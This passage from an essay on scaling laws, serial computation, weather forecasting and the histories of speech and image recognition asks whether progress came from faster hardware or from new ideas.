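Zhang and colleagues explain that Lorenz's limit on forecast range depends on how the energy of the flow is spread between large and small motions. If energy falls off steeply enough towards small scales, the range might be unlimited, so the limit is not a theorem about the atmosphere. Palmer wrote that nobody knew whether it follows rigorously from the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluid flow, and linked the question to a Millennium Prize problem about their solutions. AI agents solved that problem in 2026 by proving that solutions can break down under a smooth outside force, but the proof does not settle how fast small errors spread in real weather.

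*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) disputes the two-week figure. It reports skilful forecasts out to at least 33 days, obtained by adjusting the starting conditions of past forecasts to reduce their errors. The adjustment relied on knowing how the weather had turned out, so forecasters may be unable to find such good starting conditions in time.

### Searching further ahead

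If a program searches through sequences of choices and each step offers b options, there are b^d sequences of d steps. With ten options, looking one step further takes ten times the work, and hardware takes almost six years to improve that much.

New ideas can help greatly here because they change the base of the exponential. A chess position typically allows about 35 moves, so there are roughly 3 × 10¹⁵ sequences of ten moves. Alpha–beta pruning, a standard method that skips moves that cannot affect the final choice, reduces this to about 100 million positions in the best case. The compute-equivalent gain is about 26 million, and it grows with every further move.

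Learning which moves to examine also helps, but it may not replace search. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) reproduces results from the board game Hex. Programs at every level of training played better when they examined more positions, and only programs that searched during the game reached perfect play.

### Why learning has the exponents it has

A model that learns from examples has no grid, but Sharma and Kaplan (2020) argue in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* that it does something similar. The dimension that matters in their theory is the intrinsic dimension of the data, d, which is the number of independent ways the data vary once the model has discarded irrelevant detail. For example, if million-pixel photographs of a clock differ only in the time shown, d is 1 because the time alone is enough to identify each picture.

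Their derivation starts with a smooth function of d variables. Cut the space of inputs into N small cubes and fit a straight-line approximation in each one. The side of a cube, s, is then N^(−1/d). A straight line misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to s², so the squared error is proportional to s⁴:

error ∝ s⁴ = N^(−4/d)

If a network with N parameters can fit about N such pieces, its scaling exponent in parameters is about 4/d. Halving the error then takes 2^(d/4) times as many parameters, which is four times as many when d is 8, about a thousand times when d is 40 and about a million times when d is 80.

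Sharma and Kaplan tested this by training student networks to imitate randomly generated teacher networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They estimated d from the distances between neighbouring points inside the trained students, and the estimates were close to four divided by the measured exponent. When they added a function of three inputs to a separate function of six, the exponent matched the six-input function alone rather than all nine inputs. A problem that splits into independent parts can therefore be much easier to learn than its total dimension suggests.

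The evidence from real data is mixed. A small image classifier matched the prediction well on one standard image dataset, but the trends on three others were less clear. For language models, the measured exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, while Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90. This doesn't refute their prediction, which was only that the exponent would be 4/d or higher, but the gap is large. If the exponent were exactly 4/d, halving the loss at a dimension of 90 would take nearly six million times the parameters, compared with about 9,000 times at the measured exponent. Sharma and Kaplan's method of estimating dimension also becomes unreliable above about 20.

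*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the theory to the amount of data. With D examples, the distance from a new case to the nearest known one shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the exponent is again inversely proportional to d. This applies when the model is large enough that the number of examples limits performance. When the model is too small for the data, adding examples brings the loss quickly towards a limit set by the model's size, with an exponent of 1 whatever the task.

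Bahri and colleagues also found that changing the images or adding noise changed the exponent strongly, while merging the labels into broader categories did not. This supports the idea that the exponent depends on the inputs, although they too found the 4/d rule "less clear" on standard image sets. Neither theory covers compute directly, because the compute needed also depends on how long training takes to reach a good fit.

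If the theory is roughly right, a conceptual advance that describes the data with fewer dimensions improves the exponent. Sharma and Kaplan doubted that changing the architecture does this, since LSTMs and Transformers had similar exponents in early measurements. Later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, in which the Transformer had the better exponent, weaken that doubt. The theory also predicts that the range of model sizes over which a power law holds grows exponentially with the data's dimension, d. Progress on high-dimensional data would thus be slow but continue for a long time.

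A thousandfold increase in compute buys very different things:

| Task | Assumption | Gain from 1,000× compute |
|---|---|---|
| Solving equations on a 3D grid | 16× the work per halving | Cells 5.6 times narrower |
| Resolving all of a turbulent flow | Work grows as Re³ | Reynolds number 10 times higher |
| Forecasting a chaotic system | Errors double every 1.5 days and start in proportion to cell width | 3.7 more days |
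| Searching | Ten options per step | Three more steps |
| Learning, simple data | Exponent of 0.5 in compute | Error 32 times lower |
| Learning, complex data | Exponent of 0.05 in compute | Error 29% lower |

### Ord's scaling paradox

Toby Ord argues in his essay for Forethought that the published scaling laws are evidence of poor returns. He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. On the figures of Kaplan and colleagues, the compute needed then grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as the 11th power and the number of parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists rarely see powers above three in problems they consider tractable. Ord adds that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times the compute of the model before, and that in most areas of life people would expect such an increase in resources to bring a visible improvement.

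The 20th power is too high because it ignores the floor on the loss. Later studies subtracted the floor, and their exponents give a power between about 6.5 and 11. A floor would also produce the bend away from a power law seen in a 2022 study known as Chinchilla, which Ord takes as a sign of even worse returns. Even a power of 6.5 is steep, so accounting for the floor reduces the paradox but doesn't remove it.

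Ord himself gives the other main reply, which is that the loss is a technical measure, and a model's value to its users may rise much faster than the loss falls. In 2020, companies also had room to spend thousands of times more on a training run than anyone had before, and could reasonably expect the result to be worth it. He concludes that progress has been impressive per year but not per unit of resources, and that the scaling laws are remarkable for how smooth and long-lasting they are.

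The theory of data dimension suggests that small exponents may come more from the subject matter than from poor methods. In that case, refinements would not help a method that treats language as 50-dimensional. Ord replies that people reach general intelligence without reading the whole internet, so something must scale better. The two positions are compatible if people have a simpler description of the same data, but nobody has measured whether they do.

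### Steps that must happen in order

Some operations can run in parallel while others must wait for earlier results, a difference that a total count of operations doesn't capture. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with sudoku. In an easy puzzle, many blanks can be filled in independently, whereas in a hard one each blank depends on others. Many easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones. The Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision-making and physical simulation, requires more sequential steps and not just more parallel compute.

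Liu and colleagues define the two kinds of problem using circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates that must act one after another. A problem is parallel if, for inputs of size n, circuits can solve it with a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of n and a depth that grows no faster than a power of log n. Otherwise it is inherently serial.

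Constant-depth circuits are weaker still, because their depth does not grow with the problem. A Transformer that answers in a single pass belongs to this class, since it has the same number of layers however long the problem is. Suppose five cards are shuffled several times and we want to know where each card ends up. Following 20 shuffles one at a time takes 20 easy steps, and combining them in pairs takes five rounds. As far as anyone knows, a constant-depth circuit would need something like a table of every possible list of shuffles. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, so the table would have 120²⁰, or about 4 × 10⁴¹, entries. The problem counts as parallel, because the number of rounds grows only as the logarithm of the number of shuffles, but it is too hard for a single pass through a fixed number of layers.

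Many-body mechanics, the prediction of how a set of interacting particles will move, belongs in the serial class because particles can be arranged to compute. In 1982 Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli described a machine in which collisions between billiard balls act as logic gates. A program that could predict the balls' final positions for every possible arrangement, without working through the steps in between, could also find the result of any step-by-step computation without working through its steps. If some computations allow no such shortcut, no program can predict the balls this way for every arrangement.

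The need to compute time steps in order limits what extra processors can do for a simulation on a three-dimensional grid. Halving the cell width gives eight times as many cells, which more processors can share, but it also doubles the number of time steps that must run one after another.

### Diffusion models and written reasoning

Diffusion models, which generate most AI images and videos, start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of many successive steps. Liu and colleagues proved that these steps add little serial power. If a diffusion model with a constant-depth network can solve a problem with high probability, even with unlimited steps, then a constant-depth circuit can solve it too.

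The proof uses an earlier result on how fast such models converge. With a well-trained network, the error from stopping after T steps is roughly proportional to the output's dimension divided by T. If that dimension stays fixed as problems get longer, a fixed number of steps is enough to make the right answer more likely than not. Since each step is a pass through a network of constant depth, the whole computation also has constant depth. Running many copies with different random numbers and taking a majority vote removes the remaining chance of error.

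The theorem does not apply if the output's dimension grows quickly with the problem, if training has gone badly, or if the network has an objective other than removing noise. A video that gets longer as the problem gets harder might fall under the first exception, so the theorem is weak evidence about why video models make physical mistakes. In practice, diffusion models stop benefiting from extra steps quite early. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which image generation levelled off at about 300 steps and estimates of scene depth hardly differed between 5 and 100 steps.

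Step-by-step reasoning escapes the limit because each token the model writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the chain of dependent operations lengthens with the text. A model with 96 layers can process 32,768 tokens of existing text in 96 sequential steps, but writing that many tokens takes 32,768 passes, or more than three million sequential steps. Researchers have proved that a Transformer allowed to write enough intermediate steps can solve any problem in P, the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size.

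The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. Experiments suggest that training often finds useful ones. In mathematics tests that Liu and colleagues cite, one long chain of reasoning consistently beat a majority vote among short ones that used the same number of tokens. Consistent with this, DeepSeek's R1 could keep a running total for far longer than V3, which answered directly.

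The division between parallel and serial problems depends on the assumption that some problems in P have no shallow circuit. Complexity theorists widely believe this, but it was unproved when Liu and colleagues wrote, and they accept that their framework would be invalid without it. Even if the assumption is true, the hypothesis gives no reason to wait for an unknown idea when a step-by-step method already exists, because it concerns the kind of compute a problem needs.

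### When an approximate answer will do

Most of these results are about finding exact answers or solving the worst cases, and users often need to do neither. Liu and colleagues concede that a parallel program may handle most instances that occur in practice, or come close enough to the right answer. The worst cases are also rare in particle simulation, because few real collections of particles are arranged to act as a computer.

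How much work an approximation saves in simulating turbulence depends on which parts of the flow it replaces. Large-eddy simulation computes the big eddies and replaces the small ones with a formula. *Grid-point and time-step requirements for direct numerical simulation and large-eddy simulation* (Yang and Griffin, 2020) estimates the work required for flow along a flat plate. Resolving every eddy takes work that grows with the Reynolds number as Re^2.91. Leaving out the small eddies only lowers the exponent to 2.72, because close to the plate even the important eddies are tiny. Replacing the flow next to the plate with a formula as well lowers it to 1.14. For a hundredfold increase in Reynolds number, the full simulation needs about 660,000 times the work, while the simulation with both formulas needs about 190 times. This is a conceptual advance in the strict sense because the saving grows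 with the size of the problem, but the accuracy of the results depends on the formula for the flow near the surface.

Learned weather simulators now outperform the best physics-based models on many measures after training on about 40 years of records, although one estimate held that forecasting from data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of them. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute much of this success to the coarseness of the records, which omit the small, fast motions in which errors grow quickest. The models learn the average effect of those motions on large weather systems without reproducing their rapid error growth.

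Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested the explanation on a simplified system of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them about seven times more accurately than networks given everything. They then ran four published versions of the weather model Pangu-Weather. Forecasts from the version that advances 24 hours at a time were skilful for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the version that advances one hour at a time. The hourly version also feeds its output back into itself 24 times as often, which may explain part of the drop.

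Another weakness of the 10³⁰-year estimate was its assumption that a forecaster would look for a past day closely resembling today and see what came next. In a system with many dimensions, close matches almost never occur, for the same reason that scaling exponents fall as dimension rises. Neural networks instead fit a smooth rule and can learn from similar events in other parts of the world. Calculations based on dimension can therefore be far too pessimistic when a better method of learning is available.

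These learned approximations do not reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors, and they do poorly on extreme weather unlike anything in their records. The 33-day forecasts also came from a machine-learning model, so the missing error growth is a reason to be cautious about them. A skilful range of about nine days is still well within Lorenz's two weeks, so the approximation has greatly reduced the computation forecasts need without extending them past that limit.

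Some problems are hard even to approximate in parallel. In 1988 Lefteris Kirousis and Paul Spirakis studied the task of finding the depth of the deepest gate that outputs a 1 in a certain kind of circuit. Unless every problem in P is parallel, no parallel algorithm can guarantee an answer within any fixed percentage of the true depth. Liu and colleagues turned this into a decision problem in which an agent picks gates and earns more for deeper ones. Every parallel decision rule earns an arbitrarily small share of the best reward in some cases. These cases are artificial, though, and some applications can tolerate terrible results if they are rare enough.

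## Case histories in perception: speech and image recognition

Speech and image recognition are good test cases because sceptics published doubts that can be checked against decades of results. In both fields, error rates fell sharply between 2010 and 2012, when researchers adopted deep neural networks, which pass their input through many layers of simple units. Computers had also become far faster by then, so both sides of the dispute count these fields as evidence.

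### Waiting for a revolution in speech

In 1971 a study group under Allen Newell, a founder of AI research, recommended that speech recognisers draw on six levels of knowledge, from acoustics up to meaning. Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014), in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, recall that people expected the higher levels to need breakthroughs in AI.

The winning method, the hidden Markov model, was much simpler. It treats an utterance as a chain of hidden states, each standing for a fragment of a speech sound, and assigns a probability to each move between states and to each sound a state might produce. The probabilities of the sounds usually came from a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell curves fitted to recorded speech. The recogniser then searched for the words that best fit the recording. By the early 1990s such programs ran in real time on ordinary workstations.

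At a colloquium of the US National Academy of Sciences, two invited speakers and much of the audience thought that the best speech recognition systems made only about ten times as many errors as people. They expected small improvements to existing methods to close the gap. In *Speech recognition technology*, Levinson (1995) replied that the gap was far larger and that "a revolution in our thinking is required".

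Levinson compared speech recognition to astronomy before Newton. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre could always improve their predictions by adding circles to the planets' paths, but they learned nothing about the forces that move planets. Levinson thought speech researchers were improving transcription in the same way when they should have been studying meaning. He argued that a machine that could extract the meaning of a sentence would need no extra work to identify the words. *Speech Recognition Technology* also noted that recognisers now ran on cheap machines, which he dismissed as a by-product of progress in microelectronics. He expected painfully slow progress, with human-level recognition everywhere in 40 to 50 years, or between about 2035 and 2045.

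### Did accuracy stop improving in 2001?

Fortner (2010), in *Rest in Peas*, declared that the slow progress had ended. He wrote that accuracy had levelled off at 80% in 2001, while people reach up to 98%, and that "Adding data or computing power made no difference." Google had released a collection of a trillion words in 2006, but recognisers still confused "recognize speech" with "wreck a nice beach". He concluded that computers would need something like general intelligence before they could transcribe conversation. Kling's example of a plateau comes from this essay.

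Fortner's chart was weak evidence of a plateau. Mark Bahner, a reader of EconLog, pointed out that Fortner had used the curve for Switchboard, a set of telephone conversations between strangers, and that this curve ended in 2002. That was only a year after the supposed plateau began, too soon to show that there was one. The chart also contained another series for conversational speech, which continued to 2004 and was still improving. NIST (2001), the US standards agency that ran the tests, had reported record results that year on a related set of calls, Switchboard-2.

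In Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, the speech technologist Roberto Pieraccini attributed the lost funding instead to the Pentagon's research agency moving its money to interpreting foreign speech and text after the attacks of September 2001. He also said that an accuracy figure means nothing without a defined task. Jeff Foley of the speech company Nuance made the same point in a rebuttal that kmaclean (2010) reposted in a forum thread also titled *Rest in Peas*. Foley also rejected Fortner's statement that the core machinery had not changed since the 1960s, arguing that hidden Markov models had been a real change of method.

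Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?* contained a counterexample to Fortner's essay, although it endorsed the essay. A man who read his own poem to a recogniser in 2004 got nonsense such as "it tries to oven". When he repeated the test in 2008, the program missed only two words, though this time he had first spent five minutes training it on his voice.

The critics showed that the chart proved little, but Fortner's 80% was about right for telephone conversation. In 2011 a well-tuned Gaussian-mixture system still had a word error rate of 23.6% on the Switchboard part of a test from 2000. This rate counts wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. It was 17.1% for a larger system that was trained on 2,000 hours of speech instead of 309, made several passes over each recording and adjusted for each speaker. So more data and computing did help the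 old method, contrary to Fortner, but the gain was modest for the effort.

Besides criticising the chart, Bahner could not believe that a 2010 computer would fail to improve recognition dramatically "even if that software had not changed a bit". His view is the opposite of the first claim about compute, that faster machines running unchanged programs will not solve a problem. Commercial history is a poor test of that claim because companies kept rewriting their programs. Dragon, which made the best-known dictation software, aimed in each period to build the best recogniser that could run in real time on the desktop computers of the time.

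### What deep networks changed

Pieraccini had ended his reply to Fortner by hoping that "some smart kid from a university somewhere" would find a better recipe. In June 2010, a month after Fortner's essay, George Dahl of the University of Toronto started an internship at Microsoft. He and his colleagues kept the hidden Markov model but replaced the Gaussian mixture with a deep network (Chang, 2011, *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward*). The network took 11 successive slices of sound as input and estimated the probability of each hidden state.

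Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, applied the method to telephone calls and cut the error from 27.4% to 18.5%. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, broke the improvement into steps:

| Model of the sounds | Hours of training speech | Parameters | Error, 2000 test | Error, 2003 test |
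|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 309 | 29 million | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 309 | 44 million | 26.0% | 29.4% |
| The same, seeing neighbouring slices of sound | 309 | 45 million | 22.4% | 25.7% |
| Network with seven hidden layers | 309 | 45 million | 17.1% | 19.6% |
| Seven layers after further refinement | 309 | 15 million | 16.1% | 18.5% |
| Gaussian mixtures, several passes, adapted to speakers | 2,000 | 102 million | 17.1% | 18.6% |

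The one-layer network, similar to those researchers had tried two decades earlier, did worse than Gaussian mixtures until its input included neighbouring sounds. Arranging the same number of parameters in seven layers then cut the error by almost a quarter. Both networks did about the same arithmetic for each slice of sound, so the gain did not come from a bigger model. The finished network matched or beat a Gaussian system trained on more than six times as much speech.

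Hinton and colleagues explain the difference using points near the surface of a sphere. A suitable formula describes these points with a few numbers, while a sum of bell curves needs a great many curves to cover them. Speech is similar because the mouth and throat have only a few moving parts, however complicated the sound wave looks. Sharma and Kaplan's theory favours this kind of conceptual advance, which describes the same data with fewer dimensions.

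Computing power also mattered. Training took about 20 days on graphics processors, which Hinton and colleagues say were 10 to 100 times faster for this work than ordinary processors. Without them, one training run would have taken between seven months and five years. They write that neither the hardware nor the learning algorithms were good enough during the early attempts with neural networks.

It is harder to say which new idea mattered. Pretraining, which prepares each layer in turn before the whole network is trained, had revived interest in deep networks. But on Switchboard it lowered the error by less than one percentage point, and carefully choosing the size of the random starting values gave much of the same benefit. Most of the gain came from using neighbouring sounds as context and from predicting thousands of small sound fragments directly. Frank Seide, one of the Microsoft researchers,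 said people had commonly assumed that a network could not learn so many. The obstacle was partly this mistaken belief, and a faster computer would not have corrected it unless someone used the computer to test it.

Two years later, in the talk *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Seide (2013) reported a total reduction of over 40% in Switchboard errors and called it "arguably the largest gain" from any single technology in the field. Gains on other tasks were often smaller. In the results that Hinton and colleagues collected, error rates fell from 18.8% to 17.5% on broadcast news and from 52.3% to 47.6% on YouTube videos.

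### The claims of human parity

By 2016 the error rate on the Switchboard test had fallen to about 6%. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, reported 5.8% for Microsoft's system and 5.9% for professional transcribers. On CallHome, a harder set of calls between friends and relatives, the figures were 11.0% and 11.3%.

In their tests, a single network for the sounds, combined with an older language model based on counts of short word sequences, had an error rate of 8.6% on Switchboard. Adding neural language models lowered this to 6.6%, and combining many differently built systems lowered it to 5.8%. More training data also helped. Training the same network on 2,000 hours instead of 300 cut the error rate from 7.7% to 6.6% on Switchboard, and by more on CallHome, from 17.0% to 12.5%.

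Networks that took more compute to train were not always more accurate. In Microsoft's early versions, a plain deep network had an error rate of 13.4% on Switchboard. A 49-layer convolutional network took 50 times as long to train on each hour of speech and had an error rate of 11.1%. An LSTM, which processes the sound in sequence, took less than twice as long as the plain network and had an error rate of 10.3%. After later refinements, the convolutional network was more accurate than the LSTM, but the difference in training time remained.

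Microsoft's program was already finding better transcripts than the ones it chose. Always choosing the most accurate of its 500 top-ranked guesses for each recording would have brought the error down to 2.7%, so a faster search would not have been enough either.

Xiong and colleagues wrote that the basic structures of their networks had long been known. They also needed new software that spread training over many graphics processors and cut training time from months to between one and three weeks.

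IBM disputed the claim of parity. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) had three people transcribe the same calls and a fourth check their work. The best transcriber had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's own system had rates of 5.5% and 10.3%, so its error rate on CallHome was about 50% higher than the person's. The Switchboard test also favored the machines, because 36 of its 40 speakers appeared in the training data.

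### Whisper and the systems of 2026

OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on 680,000 hours of recordings, 340 times as much speech as Microsoft had used. It is a Transformer that writes the transcript directly, without a hidden Markov model. On clean audiobook recordings, Whisper and an earlier network trained on audiobooks both had an error rate of 2.7%. On recordings of noisy dinner parties, the earlier network's error rate was 65.8% and Whisper's was 25.5%. Most of the benefit of scale therefore did not show on the easiest test. On Switchboard calls, Whisper's error rate was 13.8%, more than twice that of the specialised systems of 2016, although the scoring rules differed.

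*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a running comparison of speech recognition systems that covered 86 of them by March 2026. The best system had an average error rate of 5.42% on short English recordings, compared with 7.44% for the third version of Whisper's large model. On longer recordings, the lowest error rate was 7.32%. The main English tests include meetings, but none is built around loud background noise, so the results are weak evidence of how well these systems recognize speech in a crowded room.

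Size does not predict accuracy well among these systems. IBM's model with one billion parameters made fewer errors than its earlier one with eight billion, and both beat a Mistral model with 24 billion. However, the models were trained on different data and cover different numbers of languages, and those that cover more languages tend to be worse at English. Several of the best systems contain a language model first trained on large amounts of text, as Levinson and Fortner might have hoped. But the top system uses a decoder without that training, so broad knowledge of language is not yet decisive on these tests.

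### Speakers whom scale has not helped as much

Comparing accents directly tests whether general scaling benefits all speakers. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest error. The average gap in error ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight sets. Errors for a minority accent sometimes rose by as much as 65 points from one generation of systems to the next.

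One cause is what developers choose to measure. Of the 61 tests in the systems' technical reports, only 12 covered accents at all. A developer who never tests an accent will not notice when a new model gets worse at it. The comparison is between systems built by different teams, so it cannot separate the effect of size from the effects of data and training. It does show that waiting for the next generation has been an unreliable way to improve recognition of minority accents.

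Work on Jamaican Patois suggests what was missing. According to *TRIDENT* (2025), which describes a system for emergency calls in the Caribbean, Whisper's large model got 89% of the words wrong. The smaller medium model got 30% wrong after further training on Patois, for which researchers had collected about 43 hours of speech. They also fitted a scaling law, in which M is the model's size and D the amount of Patois data:

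error = 158 × M^(−0.255) × D^(−0.269)

*TRIDENT* concludes that data helps more than model size, but the exponents are nearly equal. Halving the error takes about 13 times the data or 15 times the model size. Adding data is cheaper in practice, since 13 times 43 hours is only about 560 hours of recordings, while a model 15 times larger is expensive for everyone who uses it.

Between 2008 and 2023, the lowest error rates in speech recognition fell threefold for people with dysarthria, a group of disorders that affect control of the speech muscles, and fivefold for other speakers. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (2025) cites these figures and reports that 12 of 22 teams beat Whisper after receiving a large collection of impaired speech. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) notes that studies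 often find word error rates above 30% for moderate impairment and above 60% for severe impairment.

Further training on suitable recordings helps here too. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (2026) reports a character error rate of 7.8% from averaging several adapted versions of a public recogniser, compared with 15.3% for the official baseline. Character error rates are usually lower than word error rates, so this figure is not comparable with the others.

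### What became of the three claims in speech

As predicted, running the same programs on faster machines was not enough. No speech recogniser from 2001 became good at transcribing conversation just by moving to a faster computer.

It is less certain whether scaling the existing method would have been enough. Gaussian mixtures were still improving with more data in 2011, and nobody trained them on 680,000 hours of audio. Deep networks reached the same accuracy with less than a sixth of the data, so researchers had no reason to try. Recognition of accented and impaired speech has been held back mostly by a lack of recordings of people who speak that way, which neither a faster computer nor a new theory would supply.

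The boldest predictions did badly. Levinson and Fortner expected good transcription to need a science of meaning or something close to general intelligence, but it came from networks trained to predict sounds and words, though these may have learned something about meaning. Levinson's opponents were right that hidden Markov models had a long future, but wrong that the best systems would always resemble theirs. Levinson's date of 2035 to 2045 for human-level recognition everywhere could still prove accurate, even though progress has not come the way he expected.

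### From a summer project to a digit reader

Work on image recognition began with more optimism. In July 1966 Seymour Papert of MIT planned a project in which summer workers would build a significant part of a visual system. The system would first separate simple objects, such as balls and bricks, from a plain background, and later name objects by matching them with a list of known ones. Computers took nearly half a century to name everyday objects in ordinary photographs, and models still fail at some visual tasks that people find easy.

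Papert's computer was tiny by later standards, but nobody had a program that would have worked even on a larger one. Learning from labelled examples eventually worked. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits from US postcodes. Such a network applies the same small detectors at every position in the picture, and is Brooks's example of built-in knowledge. Theirs had about 10,000 parameters and trained on 7,291 digits for three days on a workstation. It then misread 5% of 2,007 test digits.

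### What was new in AlexNet

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a much larger convolutional network, AlexNet, in the annual ImageNet contest. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as wrong if the program's five best guesses did not include the right category. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%. The runner-up, which used hand-designed features, had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly higher than that of the previous year's winner, which had used similar methods.

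| Part of AlexNet | What existed before | What AlexNet's creators did |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | LeCun's digit reader of 1989 | Built one with 60 million parameters, about 6,000 times as many |
| Labelled pictures | The ImageNet collection, published in 2009 | Used 1.2 million of them, about 165 times as many as LeCun's digits |
| Graphics processors | Several groups had trained networks on them | Trained on two gaming cards for five to six days |
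| Rectified units, which output zero for negative inputs | Published a few years earlier | Used them throughout, because they sped up training several-fold |
| Altered copies of training pictures | Long in use for handwriting | Cropped, mirrored and recoloured the photographs |
| Dropout, which switches off random units during training | New in 2012, from the same laboratory | Used it to stop the network from memorising its examples |

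Other researchers had already published every part except dropout, which was a refinement. A Swiss group had used the same general approach, convolutional networks trained on graphics processors, to win smaller image contests in 2011. The 15.3% error rate also depended on averaging several networks, some of which had first been trained on a larger set of ImageNet pictures. Averaging five networks without that extra data gave an error rate of 16.4%.

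By a rough count, LeCun's network took about 7 × 10¹⁰ operations to train and AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷, some seven million times as many. That increase is equivalent to doubling every year for 23 years. LeCun's workstation would have taken nearly 60,000 years to train AlexNet.

Adding still more layers soon stopped helping. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that an ordinary network with 34 layers made more errors on ImageNet than one with 18, even on the pictures it had trained on. They added shortcuts that let information skip past layers, and the 34-layer network then did better than the 18-layer one. Their best system, which used up to 152 layers, had an error rate of 3.6% by the contest's measure, compared with about 5% for a person who had practised the task. The shortcuts made the extra layers useful while adding almost no arithmetic.

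### Karpathy's rerun of the 1989 network

In 2022 the neural network researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's digit reader and tested variations of it. He could no longer get the original digits, so he used similar ones from a later collection, shrunk to the same size. Training took about 90 seconds on a laptop, about 3,000 times faster than the original three days.

| Version | Test error |
|---|---|
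| LeCun's result in 1989 | 5.0% |
| Karpathy's rerun of the same method | 4.09% |
| Later ideas, same amount of data | 1.59% |
| Original method, about seven times the data | 2.74% |
| Later ideas and about seven times the data | 1.25% |

The later ideas were a better measure of error to train on, a better rule for adjusting the parameters, slightly shifted copies of the digits, dropout and rectified units. Together they removed about 60% of the errors. They also needed 80 passes through the data instead of 23, so training took about three and a half times the compute. Karpathy found that extra passes alone did little for the original method. LeCun's workstation could have trained the improved version in about ten days, so most of the improvement on this problem required new ideas rather than faster hardware.

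Training on seven times as much data removed only a third of the errors and, with 100 passes through the data, took about 30 times the original compute. If errors kept falling at that rate, the original method would need about 3,000 times its original compute, and far more labelled digits, to match the accuracy achieved with the later ideas. The figure would probably be higher, because a network of fixed size can learn only a limited amount.

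Karpathy's laptop result fits the claim about unchanged programs almost perfectly. On a machine 3,000 times faster, the old network misread digits about as often as before. Its error rate was slightly lower because of the substitute digits, not the speed. AlexNet was recognisably LeCun's network made thousands of times larger, so scaling the old method worked better for images than sceptics expected. But AlexNet also needed dropout, and the deeper networks that followed needed shortcut connections. As in speech, no new theory of perception was necessary.

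### Did the ideas wait for the hardware?

The main ideas behind both breakthroughs dated from the 1980s, so one could conclude that they had lacked only faster machines. The 60,000 years that training would have taken in 1989 support this conclusion, as do the months or years that a speech network would have taken on ordinary processors in 2010. AlexNet's creators expected their results to improve simply with faster graphics processors and larger datasets.

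The opposite reading is that better hardware didn't help until the method changed. AlexNet's rivals could have bought the same two gaming cards, but their error in 2012 was no lower than the year before. In speech recognition, a one-layer network performed no better than the old method until researchers changed its input, and it needed more layers to outperform that method by a wide margin. In image recognition, extra layers made networks less accurate until He's group introduced shortcut connections.

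The main constraint changed over time. In 1989 the available hardware could not have trained a network like AlexNet, whatever ideas people had. By about 2010 suitable hardware was on sale, and progress depended on researchers believing that deep networks were worth one to three weeks of computing. Cheap graphics processors also let researchers find out which of the old ideas worked.

Faster chips, larger datasets and new methods arrived together, so the histories don't allow a more precise division of credit among them. Nobody tested hand-designed features with as much compute as AlexNet used, or tried in the 1990s every training trick that a workstation could have handled. Both histories are also about problems that researchers made progress on, and people chose to retell them for that reason. Karpathy's rerun does change one thing at a time, but only for recognizing ten digits with a network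 of about 10,000 parameters.

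## Case histories in simulation: weather, proteins and nervous systems

The atmosphere, a protein and a brain all consist of many interacting parts, and researchers have tried to simulate each by computing what the parts do, step by step. Faster computers have improved weather forecasts for seventy years. They also made it possible to simulate the folding of small proteins on a purpose-built machine, before a neural network learned to predict finished structures in minutes without simulating the folding. An ordinary computer is fast enough to simulate the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, but nobody has measured enough about those neurons to know what to compute.

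### How a numerical forecast works

In the early 1900s Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed forecasting the weather by calculation. Forecasters would measure the state of the atmosphere, use the laws of motion, heat and gases to work out its state a short time later, and then repeat the calculation. According to *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015), a group in Princeton first tried this on an electronic computer in 1950, using simplified equations and past weather data. Forecasters in Stockholm issued the first real-time forecasts in 1954, but solving the full equations became possible only with the supercomputers of the 1970s.

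Many clouds and almost all turbulence are smaller than a weather model's grid cells, so the model estimates their average effect with formulas called parameterisations. Scientists have to devise and test these formulas, which largely determine a forecast's clouds, rain and surface temperature.

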